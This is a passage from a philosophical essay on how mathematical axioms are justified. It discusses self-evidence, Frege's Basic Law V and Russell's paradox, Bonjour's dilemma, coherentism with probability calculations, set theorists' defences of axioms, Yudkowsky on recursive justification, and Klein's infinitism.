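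Boghossian replies that such an expert can still find the inference compelling when she considers it by itself, even if she rejects it on balance, and that understanding "and" requires only this. Williamson answers that even this inclination can fade, as habits do. In *Boghossian on Intuition, Understanding, and the A Priori Once Again* (2020), he gives the example of a beginner in mathematics who gradually stops being tempted by a certain kind of mistake.

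Boghossian doubts that someone who no longer sees why anyone would infer "B" from "A and B" still means *and* by "and". He notes that physicists after Einstein used "simultaneous" for a different concept. He also thinks we cannot describe a child who has mastered "and" but has always refused to infer "Mary ate the apple" from a conjunction that includes it.

The beginner's example shows that a person can lose a temptation and keep the concept, but the temptation was to make a mistake, and avoiding that mistake was presumably part of mastering the concept. So the example doesn't show that someone could lose all sense of why the apple inference is good and still mean what we mean. I think Boghossian has the stronger argument about "and". His view is harder to defend for axioms, because people can reject an axiom without seeming to change the meaning of its terms. Nelson, a Princeton mathematician,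 rejected the full induction schema, and it would be odd to say he didn't know what "number" meant.

Defenders can also propose a weaker link between understanding and sentences of this kind. *Is Understanding Epistemic in Nature?* treats the exceptionless link that Williamson attacks as only one option. Boghossian suggests that there may be several ways to master a word, each through a different sentence. Williamson objects that this doesn't make any particular sentence a priori. Boghossian answers that a sentence could be a priori for the person who learned the word through it. But then A2 could be a priori for one mathematician and not for a colleague who learned addition differently, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that both can see its truth by understanding it.

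If understanding an axiom serves as a ground for believing it, dissent is a weaker objection to its self-evidence. For example, a man might see a fox in New York but take it for a dog because he is convinced that the city has no foxes. He has good visual evidence, but his theory keeps him from using it. Boghossian thinks that theory can hide the evidence that understanding provides in the same way.

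Linking understanding to assent risks dogmatism, since a theorist could dismiss every critic as someone who hasn't understood the words or has let a theory get in the way. Warren, who also defends such links, denies Williamson's charge that accepting them is dogmatic. But the risk is real in at least the case of Frege's fifth law. In 1900 a follower of Frege could have told anyone who doubted the law that they hadn't grasped what an extension is, even though the doubter would have been right about the law.

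### Basic Law V

Frege published the law in 1893, in the first volume of *Basic Laws of Arithmetic*. The extension of a concept is roughly the collection of things that fall under it, and Frege counted extensions as objects. If we write εF for the extension of F, the law for concepts is:

*εF = εG if and only if, for every x, F(x) if and only if G(x).*

For example, "equilateral triangle" and "equiangular triangle" have the same extension in plane geometry, because the same figures fall under both. The law looks like little more than an explanation of the word "extension".

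In June 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to Frege about a contradiction. To derive it, let R(x) mean that x is the extension of some concept that x doesn't fall under. In symbols, there is a concept F such that x = εF and not F(x). For example, the extension of "triangle" is not a triangle, so R is true of it. Now let r = εR, the extension of R, and ask whether R(r).

1. Suppose R(r). Then there is a concept F such that r = εF and not F(r).
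2. Since r is also εR, εF = εR.
3. By Basic Law V, the same things fall under F and R. Since r doesn't fall under F, it doesn't fall under R, which contradicts the supposition. So not R(r).
4. But then r is the extension of a concept, namely R, that r doesn't fall under. By the definition of R, it follows that R(r).

Steps 3 and 4 contradict each other. The derivation also assumes that the formula for R defines a concept. Richard Kimberly Heck proved in 1996 that Basic Law V is consistent if the formulas that define concepts are not allowed to generalise over concepts. The contradiction therefore comes from the law combined with that assumption, and someone who examined the law by itself could easily miss it.

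Basic Law V requires more objects than there can be, though it looked like an explanation of a word. In a world with just two objects, a and b, a concept may be true of neither, only a, only b, or both. The law requires a different extension for each of these four cases, but extensions are themselves objects, and there are only two. With n objects the law requires 2ⁿ extensions, which is always more than n, and Cantor's diagonal argument extends the result to infinitely many objects.

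Basic Law V was never fully self-evident, even to Frege. When he published it in 1893, he wrote that if anyone disputed his logic, it would be over this law. In 1903, in an afterword about Russell's letter, he admitted that he had never found it as obvious as his other basic laws, or as obvious as a law of logic should be. Of his six basic laws, the one that failed was the one he had trusted least. That is a tiny sample, but it suggests that differences in self-evidence were some guide to which laws were true.

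Self-evidence is still worth something, even though it can mislead. Gödel thought the paradoxes of set theory were hardly more troubling for mathematics than illusions are for physics. Boghossian makes a similar comparison with the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal even to people who have measured them. His example is naive comprehension, a close relative of Basic Law V. It is the principle that every condition determines a set of exactly the things that meet it, and he observes that it still seems true after we learn that it is false. Williamson agrees that it still seems true, but he takes this seeming to be an inclination to believe the principle, one that we resist.

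Whichever of them is right, we need something other than the impression to correct it. We measure the lines to learn their lengths, and Russell discovered that Basic Law V was false by deriving a contradiction from it. Before 1902 the law's plausibility gave Frege a reason to believe it, and I think a fairly good one, but he still needed to check the law by some other means. Examining its meaning more closely would probably not have been enough.

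Boghossian's rule about conditional concepts handles this case correctly. Someone with a conditional concept of extension accepts only that if objects can be assigned to concepts as Basic Law V requires, then extensions are assigned that way. Russell's argument then proves that objects can't be assigned that way, and no contradiction follows. The drawback, as we have seen, is that under the same rule meaning alone doesn't support A2.

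A defender of self-evidence might reply that Frege never fully understood his law, since he didn't see how many objects it required, and that only what a person fully grasps is really self-evident. That may be so, but it defends the theory by making it harder for an agent to tell whether an axiom is self-evident. Frege thought he grasped the law well enough to build arithmetic on it, and an agent who now relies on A2 would like to know that her grasp is better than his.

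### Bonjour's dilemma

Bonjour (1978), in *Can Empirical Knowledge Have a Foundation?*, turns this worry into a general argument against basic beliefs. Any theory of basic beliefs has to name a feature that makes a belief basic, such as being self-evident. Call the feature φ. Justification is supposed to lead us to the truth, so φ must be a reason to think that the belief is true. There should then be an argument of this form:

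1. Belief B has feature φ.
2. Beliefs with feature φ are highly likely to be true.
3. So B is highly likely to be true.

If the agent has to be justified in believing the two premises, B depends on other beliefs and isn't basic. If she doesn't, she has no reason of her own to think that B is true, and from her perspective it is no better than a guess. Bonjour explicitly presents the problem as a dilemma in a later book, which Rappaport (2010) quotes in *Bonjour's Objection to Traditional Foundationalism*.

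To illustrate the second possibility, Bonjour takes up David Armstrong's comparison of a person with a thermometer. Suppose someone's beliefs on a subject are true as a matter of natural law, but she doesn't know this. An observer who knew about the law could read the truth off her beliefs as we read the temperature off a thermometer, so the observer would have a reason to trust them, but she would not. She would still lack a reason if she believed in the law because she had read it in tea leaves. Bonjour compares exempting her from the need for a reason to ending a regress of causes by declaring that certain events don't need a cause.

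He restricts the argument to empirical beliefs and suggests that a priori knowledge may require foundations. He later defended rational insight as the source of those foundations. But the dilemma seems to apply to axioms as well. If an agent must first be justified in believing that A2 is self-evident and that self-evident statements are likely to be true, then her reasons do not end with A2. Defending the second of these beliefs also brings back the problem of the criterion.

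Foundationalists reply that having a justified belief is different from showing that it is justified. Steup's *Benign Infinity* illustrates this distinction, which is William Alston's, with an imagined conversation. Fred believes that the dog ate his cookie, partly because he sees the dog on the couch. Doris asks why he trusts his eyes, and he answers that clear and vivid visual experiences are usually accurate. He may have formed that belief only when she asked. His belief about the dog was already justified before then, so its justification can't have depended on an answer he hadn't yet thought of.

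Steup adds that Bonjour's requirement leads to scepticism, because beliefs about what makes a belief likely to be true would start a regress of their own. Most people have no such beliefs. The child with the pebbles has never wondered whether self-evident statements tend to be true, and it would be strange to say she has no reason to think that adding a pebble makes one more.

I think this reply refutes the claim that the agent must *believe* Bonjour's premises, but it leaves open whether she needs something else in their place. Michael Huemer and Jim Pryor hold that she doesn't. On their view, if something seems true to a person, that alone gives her some justification for believing it, unless she has reason to doubt it. Steup thinks she also needs evidence that her experience is a good guide, though this evidence can consist of memories and other experiences rather than beliefs.

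On Huemer and Pryor's view, Frege had some justification for Basic Law V simply because it seemed true to him, however much his doubts weakened that justification. On Steup's view, he also needed evidence that such impressions were trustworthy, and it isn't clear that he had much, because hardly anyone had tested general principles about extensions. A2 is in a better position because people have spent their lives testing their impressions about adding one more thing to a collection. But its extra security then comes partly from experience, not only from understanding A2.

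Hasan raises a further objection to views like Huemer's. He asks why something's merely seeming true should be a reason to think it true if merely believing it is not. He contrasts such views with a theory on which an agent is directly aware of the fact that makes her belief true. She can't be aware of the fact unless it exists, so her awareness guarantees that the belief is true. But Frege was not aware of any fact that made Basic Law V true, since there was none, and he could not tell this by reflecting on how the law seemed to him. An agent who really is aware of the fact that makes A2 true is better off than Frege was, but she may be unable to show this, even to herself.

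## Coherentism and the support axioms get from their consequences

Russell refuted Basic Law V by deriving a contradiction from it. If a false consequence can count against an axiom, true consequences may count in its favour. For example, the proof of 2 + 2 = 4 uses the axiom A2, x + S(y) = S(x + y). The truth of 2 + 2 = 4 could then give an agent a reason to believe A2, even if A2 is not self-evident and nothing more basic supports it.

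### Russell's regressive method

Russell (1907) argued in *The Regressive Method of Discovering the Premises of Mathematics* that mathematicians mostly believe their premises because they can see that the consequences are true. He remarked that shepherds probably knew that two sheep and two sheep make four sheep thousands of years before anyone discovered that 2 + 2 = 4. Textbooks start with the axioms because that order suits exposition, but people usually learn things in a different order. People were already convinced that 1 + 1 = 2 before *Principia Mathematica*, which Russell wrote with Alfred North Whitehead, took more than three hundred pages to get near a proof of it.

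The method starts from statements that are already obvious, looks for a few premises that imply them, and accepts the premises because they do. Mayo-Wilson points out in *Russell on Logicism and Coherence* that Russell therefore did not expect arithmetic to inherit its certainty from logic. Russell set two conditions on a system of axioms: it must yield the statements we already believe and think provable, and it must not lead to a contradiction. The second condition matters because a contradiction implies every statement, including every true one. Frege's system yielded arithmetic but also led to a contradiction, so it met only the first condition.

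An obvious objection is that "If A then C; C; therefore A" is a fallacy, since C may be true for some other reason. Russell knew this, and compared the method to induction in science, where a hypothesis gains support only to the extent that the facts would be unlikely without it. Ideally we would show that no other hypothesis fits the facts, but usually we just test as many alternatives as we can think of.

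Probability makes this more exact. Suppose an agent gives axiom A a probability of 0.3. A implies C, and the agent thinks C would have a probability of 0.5 if A were false. By Bayes's theorem, verifying C changes the probability of A to:

*P(A given C) = P(A) / [P(A) + P(not A) × P(C given not A)]*

This comes to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5), or about 0.46. Now suppose A has three such consequences, and that they are independent if A is false, so that learning one would not change the probability of the others. The probability that all three hold if A is false is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125. Verifying all three raises the probability of A to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.125), or about 0.77.

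The result depends heavily on the 0.5. If C would be true whether or not A is, then verifying C leaves A at 0.3. Induction is in this position because ordinary sums would come out the same without it. A number system could contain, besides 0, 1, 2 and so on, two stray numbers, a and b, each its own successor. In this system, any ordinary number plus a is b, and any ordinary number plus b is a, while a plus anything is a, and b plus anything is b. A1 and A2 still hold, and every sum of ordinary numbers is correct. But 0 + a = b, so 0 + x = x doesn't hold for every x, and induction fails. Checking sums can therefore support A2, but no number of correct sums favours induction over the theory with stray numbers. General laws such as x + y = y + x do favour it, because they fail for the stray numbers. But an agent can't verify these laws by counting, because they are about all numbers.

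The same thing happens whenever two axioms share the consequences that an agent is able to check. Let B be a rival that is incompatible with A, implies the same three consequences and starts with a probability of 0.06:

| Consequences verified | A | B | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.64 |
| One | 0.46 | 0.09 | 0.45 |
| Two | 0.63 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Three | 0.77 | 0.15 | 0.07 |

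A remains five times as probable as B throughout, while both gain at the expense of theories that made the consequences less likely. Even if the agent goes on verifying shared consequences forever, A can't rise above five sixths, about 0.83, because B always remains one fifth as probable as A. (The consequences can't all be independent in that case, because after the first three, B alone gives a fourth a probability of at least 0.69 if A is false.) The agent's original reason for preferring A, whether simplicity or self-evidence, is still the only thing that favours A over B.

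Another difficulty is that Russell was already certain that 2 + 2 = 4 when he went looking for axioms. If C has a probability of 1 before the agent considers A, the formula leaves the probability of A unchanged. Daniel Garber proposed in 1983 that in such cases the agent instead learns that A implies C. This suits finite agents because, unlike an agent with unlimited time, they have to work out what their axioms imply and can learn something new from each derivation.

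### How set theorists defend their axioms

The axiom of choice is the best-known axiom that mathematicians defended by appeal to its consequences. In one form, it states that for any collection of non-empty sets, no two of which share a member, there is a set containing exactly one member of each. Russell illustrated it with infinitely many pairs of shoes and of socks. We can pick the left shoe from every pair, but no such rule picks one sock from every pair. The axiom implies that a set containing exactly one sock from each pair exists anyway.

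Ernst Zermelo used the axiom of choice in 1904 to prove that every set can be well-ordered, meaning arranged so that each of its non-empty parts has a first member. Many mathematicians objected, including Giuseppe Peano, after whom the standard axioms of arithmetic are named. *Believing the Axioms. I* (Maddy, 1988) recounts Zermelo's 1908 reply, in which he asked how Peano had arrived at his own principles. He supposed that Peano had looked at the inferences mathematicians accept and had found his principles evident and necessary for science. Zermelo claimed that the axiom of choice passes both tests.

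Zermelo argued that the axiom of choice is evident because Cantor, Dedekind and others had used it constantly without stating it. MacTutor's *Ernst Friedrich Ferdinand Zermelo* adds that he accused his critics of using it too. He was right about some of them. Maddy notes that Baire, Borel and Lebesgue, three French opponents of the axiom, had relied on it without noticing. This is good evidence that mathematicians find the axiom natural, but weaker evidence that it is true, since they also found it natural that every condition determines a set, which leads to contradiction.

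To show that the axiom of choice was necessary, Zermelo listed seven theorems that he thought nobody could prove without it. One is that combining countably many countable sets gives a countable set, meaning one whose members we can number 1, 2, 3 and so on. A sceptic about choice could reply that these theorems are in doubt too. The argument works only on people who already believe some of the theorems, but in 1908 most mathematicians did.

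Later events strengthened Zermelo's case. Bartel van der Waerden's *Modern Algebra* of 1930 used the axiom of choice widely. Dutch colleagues persuaded him to remove it from the second edition, but other algebraists complained so strongly about what was lost that he restored it in the third. Their complaint shows that algebra is poorer without the axiom. This is a practical reason to use the axiom, but it is a reason to believe it only if the algebra they missed was likely to be true. The axiom also has consequences that many people find incredible. In 1924 Stefan Banach and Alfred Tarski used it to prove that a solid ball can be split into finitely many pieces and reassembled into two balls of the original size. Most mathematicians have accepted this theorem and kept the axiom.

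Maddy calls an axiom's support *intrinsic* if it comes from the concept of a set, as when the axiom seems obvious, and *extrinsic* if it comes from the axiom's consequences or its connections with other theories. She argues that the standard axioms of set theory never rested on intrinsic support alone. One of them, the axiom of replacement, states that if a rule assigns an object to each member of a set, those objects also form a set. George Boolos said the reason to adopt it is that it has many desirable consequences and apparently no undesirable ones.

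Consequences can also count against an axiom. The axiom of constructibility limits sets to those built up in stages by definitions. It settles many open questions, including how many real numbers there are, and adding it to the other axioms is consistent if they are consistent themselves. But it implies that a fairly simple definition well-orders the real numbers, which many set theorists find implausible. Maddy reports that the group she studied rejects the axiom for this and other reasons. Some of its defenders count the answers it gives in its favour. The two sides agree on what follows from the axiom but disagree about whether those consequences are welcome, so here the consequences need support as much as the axiom does.

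Kurt Gödel's account of extrinsic support reduces this problem. In *Russell's Mathematical Logic* (1944), Gödel endorsed Russell's comparison of axioms to laws of nature and of obvious mathematical facts to sense perceptions. In 1947 he added that we might have to accept an axiom with enough *verifiable* consequences even if it were not at all self-evident. By "verifiable" he meant that mathematicians can also prove the consequences without the new axiom, though perhaps with much more difficulty.

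*Believing the Axioms. II* (Maddy 1988) describes games in which two players take turns choosing natural numbers forever, and the first player wins if the resulting sequence belongs to a set fixed in advance. The set is *determined* if one of the players has a winning strategy. In 1970 Donald Martin proved that all Borel sets, a large class of fairly simple sets, are determined. His proof assumed the new axiom that there is a measurable cardinal, an infinite size so large that the standard axioms can't prove it exists unless they are inconsistent. In 1975 he proved the same result from the standard axioms alone, which confirmed a prediction of the new axiom. Kant (2023), in *The hidden use of new axioms*, finds extrinsic reasons of this kind in the less visible uses that set theorists make of such axioms.

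The axiom does gain support, but the table above applies to that support. Martin's second proof confirmed the axiom in the same proportion as it confirmed the claim that measurable cardinals don't exist but everything they would imply about Borel sets is true. Most mathematicians would reject that claim as contrived, and probably they should, but their reason would be a preference for simple theories rather than anything Martin proved.

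### Mutual support

If axioms support sums and sums support axioms, the chain of reasons has become a circle. Coherentists think the objection to circles wrongly assumes that justification passes along a chain from one belief to the next. In their view, justification belongs primarily to a whole set of beliefs that fit together well, and a single belief is justified because it belongs to such a set.

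Coherence has to be more than consistency. As Hasan observes, beliefs about unrelated subjects are consistent because they have nothing to do with one another. But coherence cannot require each belief to entail the others. Someone who believes that the streets are wet, that rain was forecast and that she heard thunder has a coherent set of beliefs, though none entails another. Coherence therefore comes in degrees and increases with the number and strength of the connections between beliefs. A2, a thousand sums and the habit of counting change would make a very coherent set.

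Russell thought coherence was a sign of truth, and he sometimes wrote that a body of coherent beliefs is more probable than any one of them alone. Taken literally, this is impossible, because two statements can't be more likely to be true together than either is by itself. Mayo-Wilson suggests that by "probable" Russell meant something like "well supported". The claim is also consistent with probability theory if it means that each belief may be more probable given the others than without them.

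Support in both directions is harmless as long as the agent counts each piece of evidence only once. Suppose that a few checked sums raise A2's probability, and that this makes an unchecked sum more probable. The agent must not then treat the unchecked sum's higher probability as further evidence for A2, or it could become nearly certain without checking anything else. *Circular Reasoning* borrows an illustration from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. People can count themselves by passing a sheet of paper along and each adding one to the total, but if the paper goes round in a loop, some of them count themselves again.

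But evidence has to enter a set of beliefs from somewhere. The best-known objection to coherentism, the *isolation objection*, is that the beliefs may fit together perfectly and have no connection to the world, just as a long novel can be as coherent as a history book.

In arithmetic, for example, replacing A1 with x + 0 = S(x) makes 2 + 2 = 5, as we saw. The new operation still has the familiar general properties, such as x + y = y + x, and it leads to no contradiction unless ordinary arithmetic does, because we can read "x + y" as the ordinary sum plus one. An agent that believed all this would have an arithmetic exactly as coherent as ours. If the agent only does pure mathematics, we can reasonably say that it means something else by "+" and isn't wrong. But if it also expects two pebbles and two pebbles to make five, it is wrong, and it has to count pebbles to find the mistake, because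 nothing inside its arithmetic will reveal it.

Coherentists can take the results of counting into account. In 1985 Bonjour, then a coherentist, gave a role to beliefs that perception causes in us without inference. Such beliefs have to cohere with the rest, and we keep forming them whether or not they fit, so the deviant arithmetic wouldn't stay coherent for long. Hasan answers that these are only more beliefs. He makes the same reply to a coherentist who adds the belief that such beliefs are usually true. If beliefs that fit together don't already give us a reason to think they are true, another belief that fits won't provide one.

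Russell took a middle position, holding that coherence supports a set of beliefs only if some of them are already credible by themselves. On this view, a novel's coherence doesn't support its claims, because none of them is credible by itself. In a passage that Mayo-Wilson quotes, Russell compares knowledge to a bridge on many piers, with girders connecting the piers so that each helps the others stand.

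### How much credibility coherence needs to start with

Probability theory largely supports Russell. In 1946 the American philosopher C. I. Lewis described unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. Their agreement can make the story very likely, even if we would hardly believe any one of them alone. Bonjour went further in 1985 and claimed that the separate reports need no credibility of their own.

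Suppose one of ten suspects is guilty, and each has a probability of 0.1. Two witnesses who haven't spoken to each other both name the seventh. If both were guessing at random, each had a one in ten chance of naming him whether or not he was guilty. Their agreement would be surprising, but equally so in either case, so his probability of guilt would stay at 0.1. Suppose instead that each witness is slightly better than chance, naming the guilty suspect with a probability of 0.2 and otherwise picking one of the other nine at random. Then one report naming the seventh suspect raises his probability of guilt to 0.2, two raise it to 0.36, and five raise it to about 0.86.

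Erik Olsson states the general result in *Against Coherence* (2005): if reports are independent, given the truth or falsity of what they assert, and none of them alone raises the probability of that claim, then their agreement doesn't raise it either. The reports therefore need some initial credibility, though it can be very small. Agreement among mathematicians about an axiom should count for less than agreement among independent witnesses, because most of the mathematicians learned from similar textbooks.

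Even when each report has some credibility, more coherence doesn't always mean a higher probability of truth. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proved this in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), using a model in which independent witnesses each report a different statement. Take two sets of three statements, and suppose that before anyone reports them the probabilities are as follows:

| | All true | One false | Two false | All false |
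|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Second set | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

The statements in the first set tend to be false together, while those in the second are more mixed. If each witness is half as likely to assert a statement when it is false as when it is true, the reports raise the probability of the first set to 0.30 and of the second to 0.28. If each witness is only a tenth as likely to do so, the probabilities rise to 0.76 and 0.79. The order has changed, although the connections among the statements have not. So if greater coherence must always make truth more likely, other things being equal, neither set can be more coherent than the other. Bovens and Hartmann conclude that we can rank some sets by coherence but must leave others unranked. Olsson proved a similar theorem for witnesses whose reliability is unknown.

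These results count against the view that an agent could start with premises of no credibility and make them credible by connecting them. They don't refute coherentists who deny that justification has to raise the probability of truth.

### Examining a principle by means of itself

An agent's principles of reasoning pose a harder problem than its axioms, because the agent uses those principles to judge everything else. Eliezer Yudkowsky gives an example in his essay *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom* (2008). He expects the sun to rise tomorrow because it has risen before, and he expects the future to resemble the past because that expectation has usually worked. If someone keeps asking why, his answers become circular.

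Yudkowsky keeps questioning the principle even at that point. He asks how well it has performed, whether the universe seems to be the kind in which it would work, and how his brain came to follow it. Natural selection gives him some reason for trust, since it would have removed creatures that learned nothing from experience, but also reasons for doubt, since it shaped the brain for life on the savanna and not for mathematics. He has to examine his present principles using those same principles, because he has no others, but they can still do badly, and then he would change them.

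He contrasts this with a sheet of paper that states that everything on it is true and that a helium atom has a mass of 20 grams. The sheet supports itself completely. But if we could learn the mass of helium by believing the sheet, we could learn about the world by sitting in a closed room and writing sentences. We can plausibly explain how a brain that learns from experience comes to have true beliefs, but we have no such explanation for the sheet.

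*Circular Reasoning* doubts that this separates good loops from bad ones. It reads the essay as mostly objecting to particular claims in bad loops, such as the claim that the Bible is true because God inspired it, and only hinting at a difference in form. But the loops do differ in form. The sheet uses the *statement* that it is reliable as a premise, while Yudkowsky uses induction as a *rule* and his premises are about how past predictions turned out. Those premises could have been false, and then the same rule would have led him to distrust induction.

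Yudkowsky's own example of an agent with an anti-inductive prior shows how much this difference matters. An ordinary inductive agent might use Laplace's rule of succession, which says that something that has happened r times in n trials has probability (r + 1) / (n + 2) of happening next time. The anti-inductive agent uses (n − r + 1) / (n + 2) instead, so the more often something has happened, the less the agent expects it to happen again.

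Suppose both agents have watched the sun rise on each of the past 100 days. The inductive agent gives a sunrise tomorrow a probability of 101/102, and the anti-inductive agent gives it 1/102. Each then checks its own record, which contains 99 predictions because both rules gave a sunrise a probability of 1/2 on the first day and so favoured neither outcome. The inductive agent has been right all 99 times, so by its own rule it has a probability of 100/101 of being right tomorrow. The anti-inductive agent has been wrong all 99 times, which by its own rule also gives it a probability of 100/101 of being right tomorrow. Yudkowsky has such agents defend their method on the grounds that it has never worked before.

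Each agent has used its rule to evaluate that same rule against real evidence, and the rule has passed. Passing such a test is therefore not enough to justify a principle. Appealing to natural selection does not decide between the rules either, because an anti-inductive agent that learned all earlier creatures of its kind had starved would expect not to starve.

The two agents do differ in when they approve of their own methods. Suppose the sun rises every other day, starting with the first. After nine days it has risen five times, so the anti-inductive agent gives "no sunrise tomorrow" a probability of 6/11. On four earlier days it also favored one outcome, and it was right each time. But by its own rule, four successes out of four give it a probability of only 1/6 of being right again. Being right tomorrow just means that the sun doesn't rise, so the agent has two different probabilities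 for the same event. Its method works here, but when it examines its record, it concludes that it should stop using the method. The inductive agent has been wrong four times out of four and also concludes that it should change. It can then look for a better pattern, and the alternation isn't hard to find.

So an inductive agent trusts its rule after the rule has worked, while an anti-inductive agent trusts its rule after the rule has failed. Induction's past success is an excellent reason to prefer it for anyone who already thinks that past success is a sign of future success. It gives the anti-inductive agent no reason to change, because that agent takes past success as a sign of future failure. Yudkowsky accepts this limit and doesn't expect to find an argument for induction that would persuade a listener who starts with no principles, whom he compares to a rock.

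## Infinitism and the limits of a finite mind

A chain of reasons that neither stops nor returns to an earlier reason goes on forever. Sextus thought such a chain justifies nothing, while infinitists think justification requires one. Hardly anyone defended infinitism before 1998, when the American philosopher Peter Klein published the first of a series of papers arguing for it.

### Klein's two principles

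Klein starts from two principles that he finds intuitive. The first rules out circularity, so a reason for a belief can't depend on that same belief, even indirectly. The second rules out arbitrariness by requiring an agent to have a further reason available for each of its reasons. Together they imply that any justified belief is supported by an endless series of reasons, none of which appears twice.

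Zhao (2021), in *Can Infinitists Handle the Finite Mind Objection and the Distinction Objection?*, points out that the principle about circularity counts only against coherentists who accept circular chains. Coherentists who think justification belongs to a whole set of beliefs can agree with the principle. Klein, following Ernest Sosa, replies that their view is a disguised form of foundationalism and has the same faults.

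Foundationalists reject the principle about arbitrariness, and Klein answers them with an argument close to Bonjour's dilemma. If a foundationalist ends her chain at A2, x + S(y) = S(x + y), because it is self-evident, Klein would ask her whether self-evident statements are likely to be true. If she says yes, she has given a further reason; otherwise, her reliance on A2 is arbitrary.

Foundationalists can reply, as they did to Bonjour, that she may have been justified in believing A2 before anyone asked. Klein can grant part of this because, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he is concerned with a kind of knowledge that depends on reasoning. A greyhound may know that its master is calling without reasoning about it, but an adult can also defend what she believes, and to do that fully she needs an answer to every legitimate question. Limiting the principle to this kind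 of knowledge makes it easier to accept, but also less of a threat to foundationalists, who can agree that such answers are worth having and still hold that A2 was justified without them.

### Reasons worked through and reasons available

Klein holds that a proposition is justified for an agent if an endless series of reasons for it is *available* to her. Her belief in it is justified if she has also worked through enough of the series to meet the demands of the situation, and Klein doesn't expect her to recite all of it. Someone checking a restaurant bill may need one reason for a sum, and someone writing a logic textbook may need several.

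Zhao illustrates the difference with tennis. A fan knows that Novak Djokovic has been playing perfectly and that the Australian Open suits his style. These are good reasons to expect him to win. If she believes he will win only because she wants him to, she has a justification available, but her belief isn't justified.

An agent who stops after a few reasons has given no support for the last of them. Carl Ginet, a foundationalist, holds that inference can only pass justification from premises to a conclusion, so there is nothing to pass on without a justified starting point. Klein thinks reasoning produces justification, and that each new reason adds some even if the agent hasn't yet supported that reason. He compares this to buying a car in instalments, where each payment is progress even if the buyer can't make the next one. The comparison only partly supports his view, because a lender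 can take the car back if the buyer stops paying.

### The finite mind objection

Aristotle objected to endless chains that one cannot traverse an infinite series. John Williams wrote in 1981 that only God could entertain infinitely many beliefs, but that God is surely not the only justified believer. In *Finite Minds* (2017), Atkinson and Peijnenburg follow Scott Aikin in dividing such objections into those about the number of beliefs an endless series requires and those about how complicated some of those beliefs would be.

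Noah Lemos considers it psychologically impossible to have infinitely many beliefs, while Richard Fumerton thinks we do have infinitely many, though his own foundationalism doesn't require them. The answer depends largely on what counts as a belief. A person may be thinking now that Paris is the capital of France, or she may have the belief stored in memory. Klein adds things that she would come to think after a little work. Most people have never considered whether 366 + 71 = 437, but they know that 6 + 1 = 7 and how to carry, so they would soon accept it. Klein also counts the fact that Helena is the capital of Montana as available to anyone who would look it up in an almanac.

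The earlier counting argument about finite sets of beliefs doesn't refute Klein, because most of the reasons he appeals to are beliefs the agent doesn't yet hold but could come to hold.

The objection about complexity is harder to answer. An endless series of reasons without repetitions must include some that are too long for a finite agent to read, let alone assess, unless the same words can express different reasons on different occasions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that every reason in the series might be simple enough to understand, but a language with finitely many symbols has only finitely many strings up to any given length. With 30 symbols, for example, there are about 600 trillion strings of ten symbols or fewer, so an endless series must also contain longer ones. The agent can't avoid this by thinking without words, because a mind with limited memory can be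 in only finitely many different states.

An infinitist might reply that the agent has a rule for producing the reasons, like the one-line pattern for the induction axioms. But then we can ask for a reason to trust the rule. If the agent has none, the whole series depends on a premise with no further support. If the agent does have a reason, that reason begins a new series, which the agent can again grasp only through a rule, and a finite mind cannot hold infinitely many rules.

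### The unicorn under the bed

Michael Huemer objects that Klein counts reasons as available too easily. In an example that Zhao quotes, Sue believes in unicorns without any evidence. Unicorns happen to exist, and a baby one is hiding under her bed. If anyone asked her for a reason, she would look there first, find the unicorn and cite it, but nobody ever asks. Her belief is plainly unjustified, even though she is disposed to find excellent evidence, just as other people are disposed to find Helena in the almanac.

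Zhao answers on Klein's behalf that Sue is like the tennis fan, in that her belief isn't justified but a justification for it may still be available to her. This answer is consistent, but in giving it Zhao concedes much of what Huemer wants. If evidence that nobody has ever seen can be available to Sue, its availability has very little bearing on how reasonable she is. Klein could instead limit available reasons to those an agent can work out from what she already believes. Then 366 + 71 = 437 would still count as available, but the reasons in the Helena and unicorn examples would not. The agent would also have to find her endless series of reasons using only the finite stock of beliefs and methods she has now.

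Zhao's own criticism is that Klein can't explain the tennis fan's mistake without undermining his reply to the finite mind objection. Klein explains the mistake by requiring a justified belief to be *sustained* by the agent's reasons for as many steps as the situation demands. A reason sustains a belief if the agent holds the belief at least partly because of that reason. Suppose the situation demands three steps. A woman believes A because of B, B because of C, and C because of D, but she believes D only because she would like it to be true. A good reason for D is available to her, but she doesn't use it. On Klein's account, her belief in A is justified, although it rests on wishful thinking as much as the tennis fan's does.

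The natural repair is to require that any belief that sustains a justified belief also be justified. Each reason in the endless series then has to sustain the one before it, but a disposition to work something out can't do that. Someone who writes 366 + 71 + 3 = 440 on a whim isn't justified just because she could have worked out that 366 + 71 = 437. She never did that sum, so it played no part in what she wrote.

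Zhao also considers requiring only that the agent *would* cite the next reason if she asked herself why she held a belief. This doesn't work either. A person may adopt a belief through wishful thinking, forget that she did, and be able to find a good reason for it later. Until she finds it, whatever she has inferred from the belief is unjustified.

Klein can reject the repair because he thinks unjustified beliefs can help to justify others, so Zhao's argument does not refute every form of infinitism. But if Klein rejects the repair on this ground, the agent's belief is sustained by a short chain ending in something she has no reason for, and it is hard to see what the rest of the series contributes. Aikin defends an "impure" infinitism that allows other sources of justification, such as basic beliefs. This version avoids the conflict but gives up the claim that only endless chains justify.

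### How a final premise loses its influence

In *Fading Foundations*, Atkinson and Peijnenburg (2017) defend endless chains of reasons in a different way. They assume that a reason makes a claim more probable but need not guarantee it, and they calculate what happens as the chain gets longer.

Let a be the probability of a claim if its reason is true, and b its probability if the reason is false. The reason supports the claim only if a is greater than b. If the claim has probability p₀ and the reason has probability p₁, then:

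*p₀ = a × p₁ + b × (1 − p₁) = b + (a − b) × p₁*

The reason has a reason of its own, with probability p₂. If a and b are the same at every link, then p₁ = b + (a − b) × p₂. Putting this into the first equation gives:

*p₀ = b + b(a − b) + (a − b)² × p₂*

We can replace p₂ in the same way, and so on. For a chain of n links the result is:

*p₀ = b × [1 + (a − b) + (a − b)² + … + (a − b)ⁿ⁻¹] + (a − b)ⁿ × pₙ*

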